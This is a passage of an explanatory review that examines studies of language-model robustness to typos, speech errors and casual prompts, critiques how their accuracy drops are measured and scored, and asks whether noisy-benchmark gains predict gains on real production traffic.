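A model can also get a high robustness score by being consistently wrong. The paper takes further evidence from ToRR, a benchmark for questions about tables, which gives a high robustness score to models whose scores vary little between versions of a question. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models (63%) and the lowest accuracy (4%), mainly because it was nearly always wrong and so its scores varied little.

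Ganesh and colleagues support their general claim mostly with individual comparisons and don't report a correlation between clean accuracy and typo losses for the 28 models they analysed in detail. A single pair of models can show that the more accurate model isn't always the more robust one, but not that accuracy has no predictive value. In another of their examples, the less accurate model was also less robust. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a clean accuracy of 51.8%, lower than both Qwen models, and lost far more to typos.

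### What a drop of 1.3 can show

Ganesh and colleagues report accuracy drops of 1.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 11.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Both values fit as relative drops, though the paper calls them percentage points. With 500 requests, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so neither value is possible in percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 312 clean requests right, and a net loss of 4 is a 1.3% drop. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 359 right, and a net loss of 42 is an 11.7% drop.

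The difference affects the ranking. The noisy accuracies calculated earlier follow the paper's label and put Qwen2.5 slightly ahead of Qwen2, at 61.1% to 60.1%. If the drops are relative, Qwen2 is ahead on requests with typos, at 63.4% to 61.6%, even though its drop was nine times as large.

A net loss of four answers is too small to distinguish from no loss. The evidence for a loss would be strongest if typos made four correct answers wrong and corrected none. Even then, if typos had no real effect, an exact paired test would give a 12.5% probability of a split at least that uneven. More often, typos make some answers wrong and correct others. If they made 24 answers wrong and corrected 20, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would run from a loss of 3.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

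The evidence supports the claim that Qwen2.5 lost less than Qwen2 to typos on these requests. Their net losses differ by 38 answers, or 7.6 points. If typos turned 20 wrong answers into correct ones for each model, the 95% interval for the gap would be roughly 3 to 12 points, even without pairing the two models' answers. The evidence doesn't show that Qwen2.5 is almost immune to typos, especially since its loss was the smallest of 28 models, and the best of many results is usually due partly to luck.

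Ganesh and colleagues altered the requests only once, with one random seed, and warn that the result is not a general guarantee. Most of the seed's effect averages out over 500 requests, but another seed could easily change a margin of four answers. They also don't state the noise rate. MASSIVE requests average 6.8 words, so even one typo per request would affect about 15% of the words.

The finding that removing capitals did no harm is also uncertain. The change in accuracy was exactly zero for all 28 models, which suggests that the requests had no capitals to remove. If so, the test can't show whether missing capitals matter.

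### Five studies with different errors in different places

Other recent studies do not easily settle the question because they add different errors to different parts of the prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a generator that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit history to create WikiTypo. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* applied MulTypo to ordinary English and to English rewritten to resemble a beginner's. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, altered only the instruction to translate, not the sentence to be translated.

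| Study | Noise rate | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words | 18 open models, 1 to 13 billion parameters | inference, reading, knowledge questions, maths, translation | relative drops of 3.7% to 9.9% at the lowest rate, depending on model family and size |
| WikiTypo | 20% of words requested, 8% to 15% achieved | nine fine-tuned models, 0.2 to 13 billion | inference, intents, finding names | average drops of 2.3 to 4.3 points |
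| Second-language English and typos | 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two smaller models | six, including knowledge questions and following instructions | drops of 0.6 to 10.5 points on knowledge questions at the lowest rate |
| Translation instructions | up to 40% chance of an error per character; up to 100% for random errors | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models | translation and rating translations | more errors usually mean lower scores, largely because of extra text |
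| Study of 41 models | not stated | open models, up to 9 billion | intents | relative drops of 1.3% to 25.9% among the models discussed |

As with RobTest's typos, the same percentage can describe different amounts of noise. MulTypo calculates the number of typos by multiplying the rate by the number of words, but some words can receive more than one typo, so a rate of 70% can put errors in fewer than 70% of the words. In the translation study, a 40% chance applies to each character, so a short instruction can have an error in nearly every word.

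In WikiTypo, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues altered 14% of the words in natural language inference examples from XNLI and in voice commands from SNIPS. The inference examples average 27 words in English and the commands average 9, so a typical inference example had almost four errors and a typical command had only slightly more than one. Accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points on inference and by less than one point on intent classification. The number of errors per example probably explains part of the difference, so these results don't prove that intent classification is naturally more robust.

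WikiTypo also contains errors that aren't misspellings. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues kept pairs of words that differ by one letter, including real words that mean something else. One German example changes "hören" (to hear) to "hörten" (heard), which is a grammatical error in that sentence but not a spelling error. For the name-finding task, they simulated keyboard errors instead, because their list of Wikipedia errors contained few misspelled names. The average of 2.3 to 4.3 points therefore combines errors collected from Wikipedia with simulated ones.

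### Realistic typos and random ones

MulTypo is the most careful attempt to imitate real typists' errors. It alters longer words more often and never changes a word's first letter. It can replace a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, insert a letter, delete one, or swap two adjacent letters in a word that people type with different hands. Insertions are less common than the other three. It skips numbers, whether written as digits or words, because an altered number could change the correct answer.

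Zhao and colleagues had at least 15 people per language judge whether 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that made the same four kinds of change without keyboard rules. On average, English readers called 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 from the naive generator. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

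This is useful evidence, but the instructions favoured MulTypo. They described natural typos as similar to mistakes people make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent keys as an example. Readers who look for adjacent-key errors will prefer a generator built around them. A comparison with typos from recorded keystrokes would be a stronger test of realism.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models cope better with MulTypo's errors than with naive ones. They suggest that models have already seen similar human typos in their training data. The following scores are for Google's Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

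| Task | Naive, 10% | WikiTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Naive, 70% | WikiTypo, 70% | MulTypo, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Reading | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| Maths | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

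The explanation from training data doesn't fit these results well. WikiTypo's errors come from real people, so if familiarity protected the model, they should have lowered its scores least. At the highest rate, however, they lowered four of the five scores more than naive errors did. Zhao and colleagues also write that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two, but in their results, which include a 40% rate, MulTypo had the smallest effect of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons.

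MulTypo leaves numbers and first letters unchanged, which may explain more of the difference. At the highest typo rate, the maths score was 38.8 with MulTypo and 12.0 with naive errors, by far the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues say only that the naive generator uses the same operations without keyboard constraints. If it also altered numbers, some of its maths problems no longer had the original answer. A fair comparison would exempt the same words from errors in all three conditions.

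In a second comparison, with Qwen3 4B, MulTypo did significantly less harm than naive noise in reading and maths at every rate, and in translation at the highest rate. The difference was never significant for inference or knowledge questions. It is therefore reasonable to say that models handle realistic typos better in some tasks, but the reason is still unclear.

The effect of typos also depends on the language. With 10 typos per 100 words, the Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose from 56.4 to 57.5 in English. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. They lost 5.6% in English, a larger share than in French, German, Russian or Arabic, although Zhao and colleagues say that English was consistently the most robust language. A general finding that typos consistently degrade performance may therefore not hold for a particular language and model.

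### Larger models and the choice of metric

Comparing models of different sizes from one family is a better test of whether more capable models are more robust, because the models share most of their design. The Gemma results support the idea. At the lowest typo rate, the relative drop was 9.9% for the smallest model, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. The Qwen results don't, because the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%.

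Results from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues for Google's mT5 family depend on the metric. The last column below, which isn't in their paper, gives the loss as a share of the accuracy above guessing. Guessing has an accuracy of one third on inference with three possible answers.

| mT5 model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with WikiTypo | Points lost | Share lost above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 69.1 | 64.6 | 4.5 | 12.5% |
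| 580 million | 79.5 | 73.6 | 5.9 | 12.7% |
| 1 billion | 83.8 | 78.3 | 5.5 | 10.9% |
| 3 billion | 86.0 | 80.9 | 5.1 | 9.8% |
| 13 billion | 87.3 | 82.9 | 4.4 | 8.1% |

The smallest and largest models lose about the same number of points, but the smallest started much closer to chance, so it loses a clearly larger share of its above-chance score. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues call the smallest mT5 the most vulnerable, although their average over all tasks, in points, ranks it second of five. Someone could use the same experiment to argue either that size helps or that it hardly matters.

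Further training to follow instructions, another kind of capability gain, raised clean scores in the MulTypo study but didn't make models more robust. The instruction-tuned Gemma models' maths scores fell from about 48 to about 33 with 40 typos per 100 words. Adding more worked examples to the prompt also left the drop nearly unchanged.

Overall, the evidence suggests that more capable models often lose less accuracy when prompts contain typos, but exceptions are too common for accuracy on clean prompts to replace a typo test.

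### When errors disturb the scoring

A lower score on prompts with typing errors may mean that the model misunderstood the request, or that it understood but answered in a form the scoring program couldn't handle.

In a study of translation, Schmidtová and colleagues altered four standard instructions to simulate several kinds of user, such as second-language writers and people who type carelessly. They then measured the correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original. It was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors and 0.18 for simplified phrases. These correlations measure how consistently quality fell as instructions got worse, but they don't measure how far it fell.

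Schmidtová and colleagues read the outputs and found that most models' translations stayed much the same. Lower scores usually came from additions such as "here is your translation", a repeated source sentence or an explanation of word choices. Automatic metrics count these additions as part of the translation, but a user could ignore them. GPT-4o-mini was an exception because its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

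Models sometimes translated correctly even when the instruction was unreadable, apparently because the names of the languages and the sentence to be translated were still intact. The choice among the four correctly spelled instructions affected translation quality more than most realistic errors did, so two papers' results may differ more because of their prompts than because of their noise.

Scoring can also miss a failure. If a model replies in Russian when the user asked for Ukrainian, the translation metric COMET may still give the reply a high score. A paper that reports only COMET scores would then understate how much typing errors harm translation.

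Typing errors in a prompt can also affect a language model used as a judge. Schmidtová and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate translations and put spelling errors into its instructions. They recorded a zero whenever it didn't return a rating in the required format. If a judge would rate every translation 80 out of 100 but 5% of its replies are in the wrong format, this rule lowers the average to 76, even though its judgement is no worse. The spelling errors had a weak effect on how well the model's ranking of translation systems agreed with people's, and the zeros make it hard to tell how much of that effect came from worse judgement and how much from worse formatting.

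Ganesh and colleagues used an even stricter rule, requiring models to return exactly one intent label within 20 tokens (sub-word pieces). One small reasoning model scored zero on clean text because it used all 20 tokens on reasoning before giving an answer. A model that comments on a typo could fail the same way. Since the paper doesn't report how many answers were invalid, formatting may partly explain the difference between the two Qwen models.

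The MulTypo study limited maths answers to 200 tokens, even though it asked the models to reason step by step. If typos lead a model to restate or correct the question first, it may reach the limit before it gives an answer. This could exaggerate the drop in maths performance, which was among the largest.

Typos can change what the correct response is. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. In the study of second-language English, typos could fall anywhere in these prompts except in numbers. If a typo turns a request to use the word "forest" into a request for "forst", a model that follows it literally may fail a check for the original spelling.

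The same study used GPT-4o to grade open-ended answers but doesn't specify whether the judge saw the clean or the misspelled question. If it saw the misspelled one, the noise affected both the model and the judge. Showing the judge the clean question would fix this, although a sensible reply that asks what a misspelled word means might then look strange. Researchers could reveal such problems by reporting invalid and cut-off answers separately, and by having people read a sample of the answers that became wrong when misspellings were added.

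### Results for GPT-5.2 and the reuse of older figures

*Individual and Combined Effects* is the only one of the five studies that tested models near the frontier, meaning the most capable models of their time. These are its results for typos in ordinary English on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and on IFEval:

| | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
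| MMLU, clean | 85.7 | 83.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| MMLU, 10 typos per 100 words | 84.9 | 81.6 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
| MMLU, 70 typos per 100 words | 80.8 | 77.3 | 62.6 | 50.1 |
| IFEval, clean | 78.4 | 74.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| IFEval, 70 typos per 100 words | 52.9 | 55.5 | 43.4 | 37.7 |

At the lowest rate of typing errors, GPT-5.2 lost less than a point on MMLU. At the highest, it lost 4.9 points on MMLU but 25.5 on IFEval, more than any of the other three models. Altered keywords may account for some of the IFEval loss, but a developer still couldn't have predicted that loss from the MMLU result.

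Llama 3's clean score looks suspicious, which weakens the apparent evidence from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 against the idea that accuracy brings robustness. The two models have clean scores that are identical to the decimal, but typos lower those scores by very different amounts. Ten typos per 100 words lowered Llama's score by 10.5 points in ordinary English but by only about 1 point on average in the second-language versions. The paper attributes such patterns to saturation, meaning that once one kind of noise has lowered the score, another adds little. However, the other three models show no comparable jump at this rate, and a copied or wrongly measured baseline would also explain the pattern. Rerunning the clean test would show whether the baseline is wrong.

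The baseline also affects the study's main conclusion, that second-language English and typos together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. On average, rewriting in second-language English lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score by 15.3 points and the highest typo rate lowered it by 4.9. Together they lowered it by 19.7 points, close to the sum of 20.2. The paper reports an interaction of about 10.8 points for GPT-5.2, but its published scores give an average interaction close to zero over the three typo rates. Only Llama shows a large interaction on MMLU.

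Some of the 15-point loss from rewriting may also reflect missing information rather than poor robustness. The rewriting program simplified the questions to a beginner's level, which could have removed details needed to answer them. All four models lost least on the version modelled on French speakers, so some versions may have preserved the questions better than others. Human checks of the rewritten questions would show how many still had the same answer.

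Applying older figures to newer systems raises a further problem. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported drops of 20% to 33% for adversarial prompts. A 2026 legal paper cites these drops to support an expectation about frontier systems, although it also calls for direct measurement. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that *PromptRobust* covered mostly classification tasks. Its prompts also came from tools designed to cause model errors, so the reported drops are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary typing errors.

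In relative terms, GPT-5.2's MMLU score fell by 0.9% at the lowest typo rate and 5.7% at the highest, both far below the older range. Its IFEval score fell by 32.5%, which is within that range, but only with 70 typos per 100 words and a scoring method that the typos may have disrupted. The older figures would have been much too pessimistic for MMLU and apparently accurate for IFEval, and readers can't tell from them which case applies to a new model.

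## Whether benchmark gains carry over to production data

Developers use noisy test sets because they expect a model that does better on them to do better with their own users. That expectation combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- The types of noise in the test also occur in production data. To check this, someone has to take a sample of real messages and count how many contain each type.
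- Models rank in the same order on the test and in production. This requires scores for several models on both, and therefore correct answers for the production sample.
- A gain on the test brings a gain of similar size in production. This requires scores for the same model before and after a change, again on both.

Gains on a noisy benchmark may not carry over to production data. Misspellings are surely common in messages to chatbots, but handling them better helps little if the system already understands most misspelled requests. Karpukhin and colleagues added noise to their training data and recovered half of the performance lost to inserted misspellings, but this had no clear effect on Reddit comments.

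Papers often claim that the noise they test is common in production data without giving numbers. Sengupta and colleagues write that their seven noise types are prevalent in the traffic of a dialogue service. They work at Amazon and may well have seen such traffic, but they don't report how often each type occurs.

### Simulated noise and human speech

In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) compared simulated noise with requests that people spoke aloud. Their toolkit, LAUG, changes single words, rewrites whole requests with a language model, and adds hesitations and self-corrections ("I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge"). It also imitates speech recognition errors by converting requests to synthetic speech and transcribing the audio with DeepSpeech2. The models had to identify dialogue acts, which are structured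 descriptions of what a user means, such as wanting a train that reaches Cambridge by 13:45.

For the human speech, Liu and colleagues took 120 combinations of dialogue acts from the test set of MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about services such as trains and restaurants. Speakers expressed each combination in two different ways, in their own words, at their own computers and with whatever background noise there was. DeepSpeech2 transcribed the 240 recordings, and people checked the labels. These are the F1 scores:

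| Model and training | Clean test set | Simulated noise | Human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU, ordinary training | 91.3 | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| MILU, with LAUG noise | 91.4 | 88.6 | 66.8 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 93.4 | 87.0 | 65.2 |
| BERT, with LAUG noise | 93.3 | 91.1 | 69.1 |

Training on LAUG's noise raised BERT's score by 4.1 points on simulated noise and 3.9 on human speech. For MILU, which doesn't build on a pretrained language model, the gains were 4.4 and 3.2. The four systems, which are the two models with and without this training, rank in the same order on both noisy tests, but on the clean test both versions of BERT score higher than both versions of MILU. The experiment therefore gives some support to the claims about rankings and the size of gains.

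The gains look less similar as a share of the points lost. Simulated noise lowered BERT's score by 6.5 points, and the training recovered 64% of that loss. On human speech, BERT scored 28 points below its clean score, and the training recovered 14% of the gap. Liu and colleagues explain that a real request can combine several problems, while LAUG tests them separately. There is also no control set with clean versions of what the speakers said, so part of the 28-point gap may come from requests that are hard even without noise.

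DeepSpeech2 produced both the recognition errors in the training data and the transcripts of the human speech, so a company with a different speech recogniser might see a smaller gain. If F1 behaved like accuracy on 240 independent requests, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points. Pairing would reduce the error of the gains, but the gains remain uncertain.

Liu and colleagues sorted BERT's errors on human speech by cause. Unfamiliar wording caused the most errors, and training on LAUG's noise reduced them only from 21 to 20. Errors caused by features of speech fell from 14 to 11. The analysis covers 48 wrong outputs before the training and 44 after. That seems too few for an F1 of 65 on 240 requests, so the analysis may cover only part of the test.

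Liu and colleagues told their speakers, who weren't customers, what to express, so the recordings can't show what real users ask for or how often. The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), one of a series of shared tasks for dialogue research, also had a track on spoken conversations. Such a track can compare many teams' systems on the same speech, but it can test the claim about production rankings only if the speech comes from users of a deployed system.

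### Misspelled queries from a search log

Search engine logs contain spelling errors that people made in ordinary use. For *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) took 60 misspelled queries from the log of a large search engine and paired them with corrected versions. Human assessors judged how relevant passages were to the queries. The resulting test set, DL-Typo, has both real noise and a control set of corrected queries.

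It tests dense retrievers, which represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to the query. A single typo can change a query's vector considerably because BERT splits "infromation", for example, into four pieces but keeps "information" as one. For larger tests, Zhuang and Zuccon use a generator that adds one typo to each query, following five rules based on common misspellings in search logs. It skips very short and very common words.

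In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) tested ten retrievers on both kinds of typo. They trained BERT and CharacterBERT, which builds each word's representation from its letters, in five ways each. One used only correctly spelled queries, another added misspelled ones, and the other three also trained the retriever to treat a query and its misspelled version alike.

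The synthetic typos are in ten misspelled versions of each of 6,980 queries from the search dataset MS MARCO. The scores for clean queries and synthetic typos are MRR@10, which gives a query 1 if the first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The scores for real typos are nDCG@10, which also accounts for how relevant each of the top ten passages is.

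| Model and training | Clean queries | Synthetic typos | Real typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.529 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.332 | 0.274 | 0.469 |
| CharacterBERT, contrastive | 0.330 | 0.263 | 0.466 |
| BERT, dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.432 |
| CharacterBERT, typos added | 0.326 | 0.258 | 0.414 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.392 |
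| BERT, contrastive | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.387 |
| BERT, typos added | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.398 |
| CharacterBERT, no typos | 0.321 | 0.162 | 0.268 |
| BERT, no typos | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.276 |

The top five retrievers rank in the same order on synthetic and real typos. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.95, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. It is still 0.93 without the two retrievers that never saw typos in training. The correlation between clean queries and real typos is only about 0.15. The paper doesn't report these correlations, but they can be calculated from its scores. The synthetic test was much more useful than the clean one for choosing a retriever that can handle misspelled searches.

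Sixty queries are too few to reliably rank retrievers with similar scores. Three of the BERT retrievers have nDCG scores between 0.387 and 0.398 on real typos, and their order could easily be due to chance. Under MRR, second and third place swap. Tasawong and colleagues found their own method, dual self-teaching, significantly better than the runner-up in every comparison on synthetic typos, but in only three of six on real ones.

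The evidence on the size of gains is mixed. The next table compares dual self-teaching with training on clean queries. Both tests use MRR, limited to the first ten results for synthetic typos. The share recovered is the gain divided by the loss that typos caused before dual self-teaching.

| Model | Gain, synthetic typos | Share recovered | Gain, real typos | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
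| BERT | 0.117 | 62% | 0.127 | 29% |
| CharacterBERT | 0.126 | 79% | 0.366 | 80% |

CharacterBERT gained almost three times as much as BERT on real queries, although the synthetic test had suggested about the same benefit for both models.

The generator's synthetic typos did about as much damage as real ones. Synthetic typos lowered the score of the BERT retriever trained on clean queries by 57%, and real typos lowered it by 51%. For CharacterBERT, the losses were 50% and 55%, respectively.

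DL-Typo can't show how much a search engine would gain overall, because every query in it is misspelled and it doesn't include the share of misspelled queries in the log.

### When synthetic noise has the wrong strength

*NoiseQA* (2021) compares synthetic and natural versions of the same noise in questions for a question-answering system. For the natural speech errors, three people read the questions aloud and a speech recogniser transcribed them. In the synthetic version, a program did the reading. There are similar pairs of test sets for typing errors and for questions that a machine translated from other languages. The amounts of error in the words differ considerably:

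| Source of errors | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 23.9 | 7.4 |
| Speech recognition | 16.6 | 30.7 |
| Machine translation | 29.4 | 43.3 |

In the natural sets, speech recognition causes about four times as much error as typing, but the synthetic sets make typing look like the bigger problem. Synthetic speech is clear and has no background noise, which makes recognition too easy. People also probably notice and fix many of their typos, which a generator doesn't do.

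The size of the gain from noise training usually depends on how much noise there is. In the German translation test, the same training helped a great deal when many words had errors and hardly at all when few did. A generator that produces convincing typos can therefore still exaggerate the gain if it produces more of them than production data contains.

The natural sets have the advantage of being reusable. A revised version of *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) includes all three, with 1,190 questions each, among its 12 test sets. But the people who spoke and typed these questions were also reproducing ones they had been given, so although the errors are natural, users wouldn't necessarily ask these questions.

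### What real coding requests leave out

Noise may not be the most common difference between benchmarks and production data. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to coding agents, which are language models that edit a software project to fix a bug or add a feature. The usual benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, take their tasks from issues that developers reported on GitHub. *RealSWE* compared these tasks with 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 real sessions with coding agents.

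Most of the real requests (88%) only stated the problem or the wanted feature ("Server crashes on empty input, fix it"), sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. Only 7% of the 1,229 benchmark problems were that sparse. The rest also described, for example, the correct behaviour or the steps that reproduce the bug. Most real requests (87%) were casual in tone, while most benchmark problems (94%) were formal. GPT-5.4 sorted the texts into these categories.

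These counts are the right kind of evidence for testing the claim about occurrence, and they are evidence against the benchmarks. But they cover only the first request of a session, so they leave out anything the user explained later.

Kim and colleagues then made realistic versions of 381 benchmark tasks. They removed information until the mix matched the real requests, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rest in a casual style. The software project and the correct solution stayed the same. All seven models solved fewer tasks:

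| Model | Original | Realistic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average loss is 6.4 points. First place and the last three places don't change, but MiMo V2.5 Pro rises from fourth to second. Kim and colleagues report that its position relative to Qwen3.7 Plus improved by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3. But the improvement calculated from the published rates is only 1.5 points, from 1.0 behind to 0.5 ahead. The change in ranking is therefore less certain than the fall in scores. The comparison did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

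They also tested style and content separately on four of the models. Rewriting a full description in a casual style made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, but leaving out the desired behaviour of a bug fix lowered the success rate by 8 points on average. Testing only more informal language would have made these agents look robust, without revealing the effect of missing information.

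The shorter request leaves out information the agent needs, so the 6.4-point drop isn't strictly a loss of robustness. An agent that fixes a crash in a sensible way may still fail if the benchmark's tests require different behaviour that the request no longer mentions. In practice, a user might accept the first fix or explain what they meant. The experiment allows neither, so it can't measure how often these agents satisfy real users.

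### A company that could not share its data

*The Hidden States Cookbook* (Bogachov, Letov and Zhao, 2026) describes work with Axya, a company whose chatbot answers questions about manufacturing supplies from a database. The researchers wanted a small intent classifier that could handle the greetings, thanks and remarks that users put around their questions. Axya couldn't share customer conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons, so the researchers used the public datasets BANKING77, which has 77 banking intents, and CLINC150, which has 150 intents from various domains. A rule-based generator added greetings, extra clauses, self-corrections, follow-up questions and a few typos.

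The classifier is based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which produces a vector for each token of the request. The classifier needs a single vector, and Bogachov and colleagues compared ways of getting one, known as pooling. The default takes the vector of the last token. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights, so that "hello" can count for less than "delivery". They trained each version with ten random seeds. These are the average F1 scores:

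| | BANKING77, clean | BANKING77, noisy | CLINC150, clean | CLINC150, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default classifier | 88.80 | 87.67 | 86.66 | 86.42 |
| Last token, new final layer | 90.79 | 89.97 | 89.56 | 88.78 |
| Attention pooling, new final layer | 90.74 | 90.31 | 88.81 | 89.25 |

Bogachov and colleagues recommend attention pooling for noisy interfaces because it beat the default by 2.64 and 2.83 points on noisy text. But most of that gain has little to do with noise, since attention pooling also beat the default on clean text, by 1.94 and 2.15 points. The default classifier scored only 1.1 and 0.2 points lower on noisy text than on clean text, much less than the gains from attention pooling on noisy text.

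Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing the classifier's final layer. With the new layer, attention pooling scores 0.34 and 0.47 points higher than last-token pooling on noisy text. Scores vary enough between seeds that either difference could be due to chance.

The study uses no text from Axya's users, so it doesn't test any of the three claims about them. Bogachov and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may contain part numbers, technical jargon, mixed languages or several questions at once, and that the ranking of pooling methods may change with the noise. They also measured F1 rather than whether the chatbot retrieved the right data. Their results justify trying the new final layer on Axya's own conversations, but not expecting a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points there.

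### Weighting gains by traffic

A company that can't publish its messages can still count them. If $w_k$ is the share of requests with noise type $k$ and $g_k$ is the gain on that type, the expected gain in production is

$$G=\sum_k w_k\,g_k$$

with clean requests counted as one of the types. Sengupta and colleagues' results for voice-assistant commands (SNIPS) show how much the weights matter. Their best-proportion training mixture has a published average gain of 13.1 points in intent accuracy, nearly all of it from text in capitals. The traffic shares in this table are invented:

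| Type of request | Share of traffic | Gain in points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| All capitals | 1% | 75.3 | 0.75 |
| Misspelled | 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Abbreviated | 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Reworded | 2% | about 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100% | | about 1.2 |

With these shares, the company could expect a gain of about 1.2 points. For a gain of 13.1 points, about 17% of its users' requests would have to be in capitals, with clean requests making up the difference.

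A gain of 1.2 points can still be worthwhile. With the same shares, the model without noise training gets 2.4% of requests wrong and the model with it gets 1.2% wrong, so noise training would halve the errors. But more than a third of the gain comes from the half-point improvement on clean requests, which is small enough to be due to chance.

For slot labeling, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 0.1 points of F1, compared with the mixture's published average gain of 15.6 on SNIPS. The mixture lowered F1 on clean requests from 97.0 to 95.8. With 90% clean traffic, that lowers the overall score by 1.1 points, while the gains on noisy requests raise it by about 1.2. The total becomes a loss if fewer than about 0.9% of requests are in capitals. It is approximate because F1 scores for different groups of requests don't average exactly.

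The formula only corrects for how common each type of noise is. It still assumes that a gain on the benchmark's misspellings would be the same on the company's, which didn't hold for BERT and CharacterBERT on real search queries. It also assumes that every request fits one type, but in Liu and colleagues' error analysis, about a quarter of BERT's errors on human speech involved several problems at once.

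### Obstacles and partial remedies

None of these studies scored the same models on both a noisy test set and live traffic. Privacy is one reason this comparison is difficult. Even when a company builds a benchmark from real requests, it may not release it. Kim and colleagues mention CursorBench, which uses prompts from real coding sessions but isn't open to outsiders.

A company could instead publish statistics about its messages without releasing the messages themselves. With the share of each noise type, anyone could repeat the calculation above for a new model. If the company also tested a few public models on its private sample and published their scores, others could check whether the public benchmark ranks those models in the same order. They would have to trust the company's labels, but that is still better than having no production figures.

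Another option is to imitate users. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite test questions in the style of invented people, with details such as age, education, native language and occupation. They produced up to 1,200 versions of each question and used a language model to check that each version kept the necessary information. Some styles led to low scores for nearly all of the ten models they tested. Truong and colleagues don't claim that the styles match how real people write, and the method can't show how common any of them is. But a company could use the results to decide which styles to look for in its logs.

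Missing labels are a separate problem, because logs contain requests but not the correct answers. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) used simulated typos because no large dataset of misspelled questions with known answers existed. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) still used DL-Typo's 60 queries for real typos and a generator for the rest.

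Comparing two models takes fewer labels than measuring each one's accuracy. Requests that both models answer the same way can't affect the difference in accuracy, so people only need to label the disagreements. Suppose two intent classifiers disagree on 3% of 10,000 logged requests. Labelling those 300 gives the exact difference in accuracy on all 10,000. If the better model is ahead by 1.2 points, the standard error is about 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect a gain like the one in the traffic example.

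If requests in capitals make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 100 of them. To measure the gain for each noise type, a company can label more examples of the rare types, then weight the results by each type's true share of traffic to estimate the overall gain. The company first has to sort the log by noise type, which is easy for capitals because a program can find them, but harder for paraphrases because they have no visible error.

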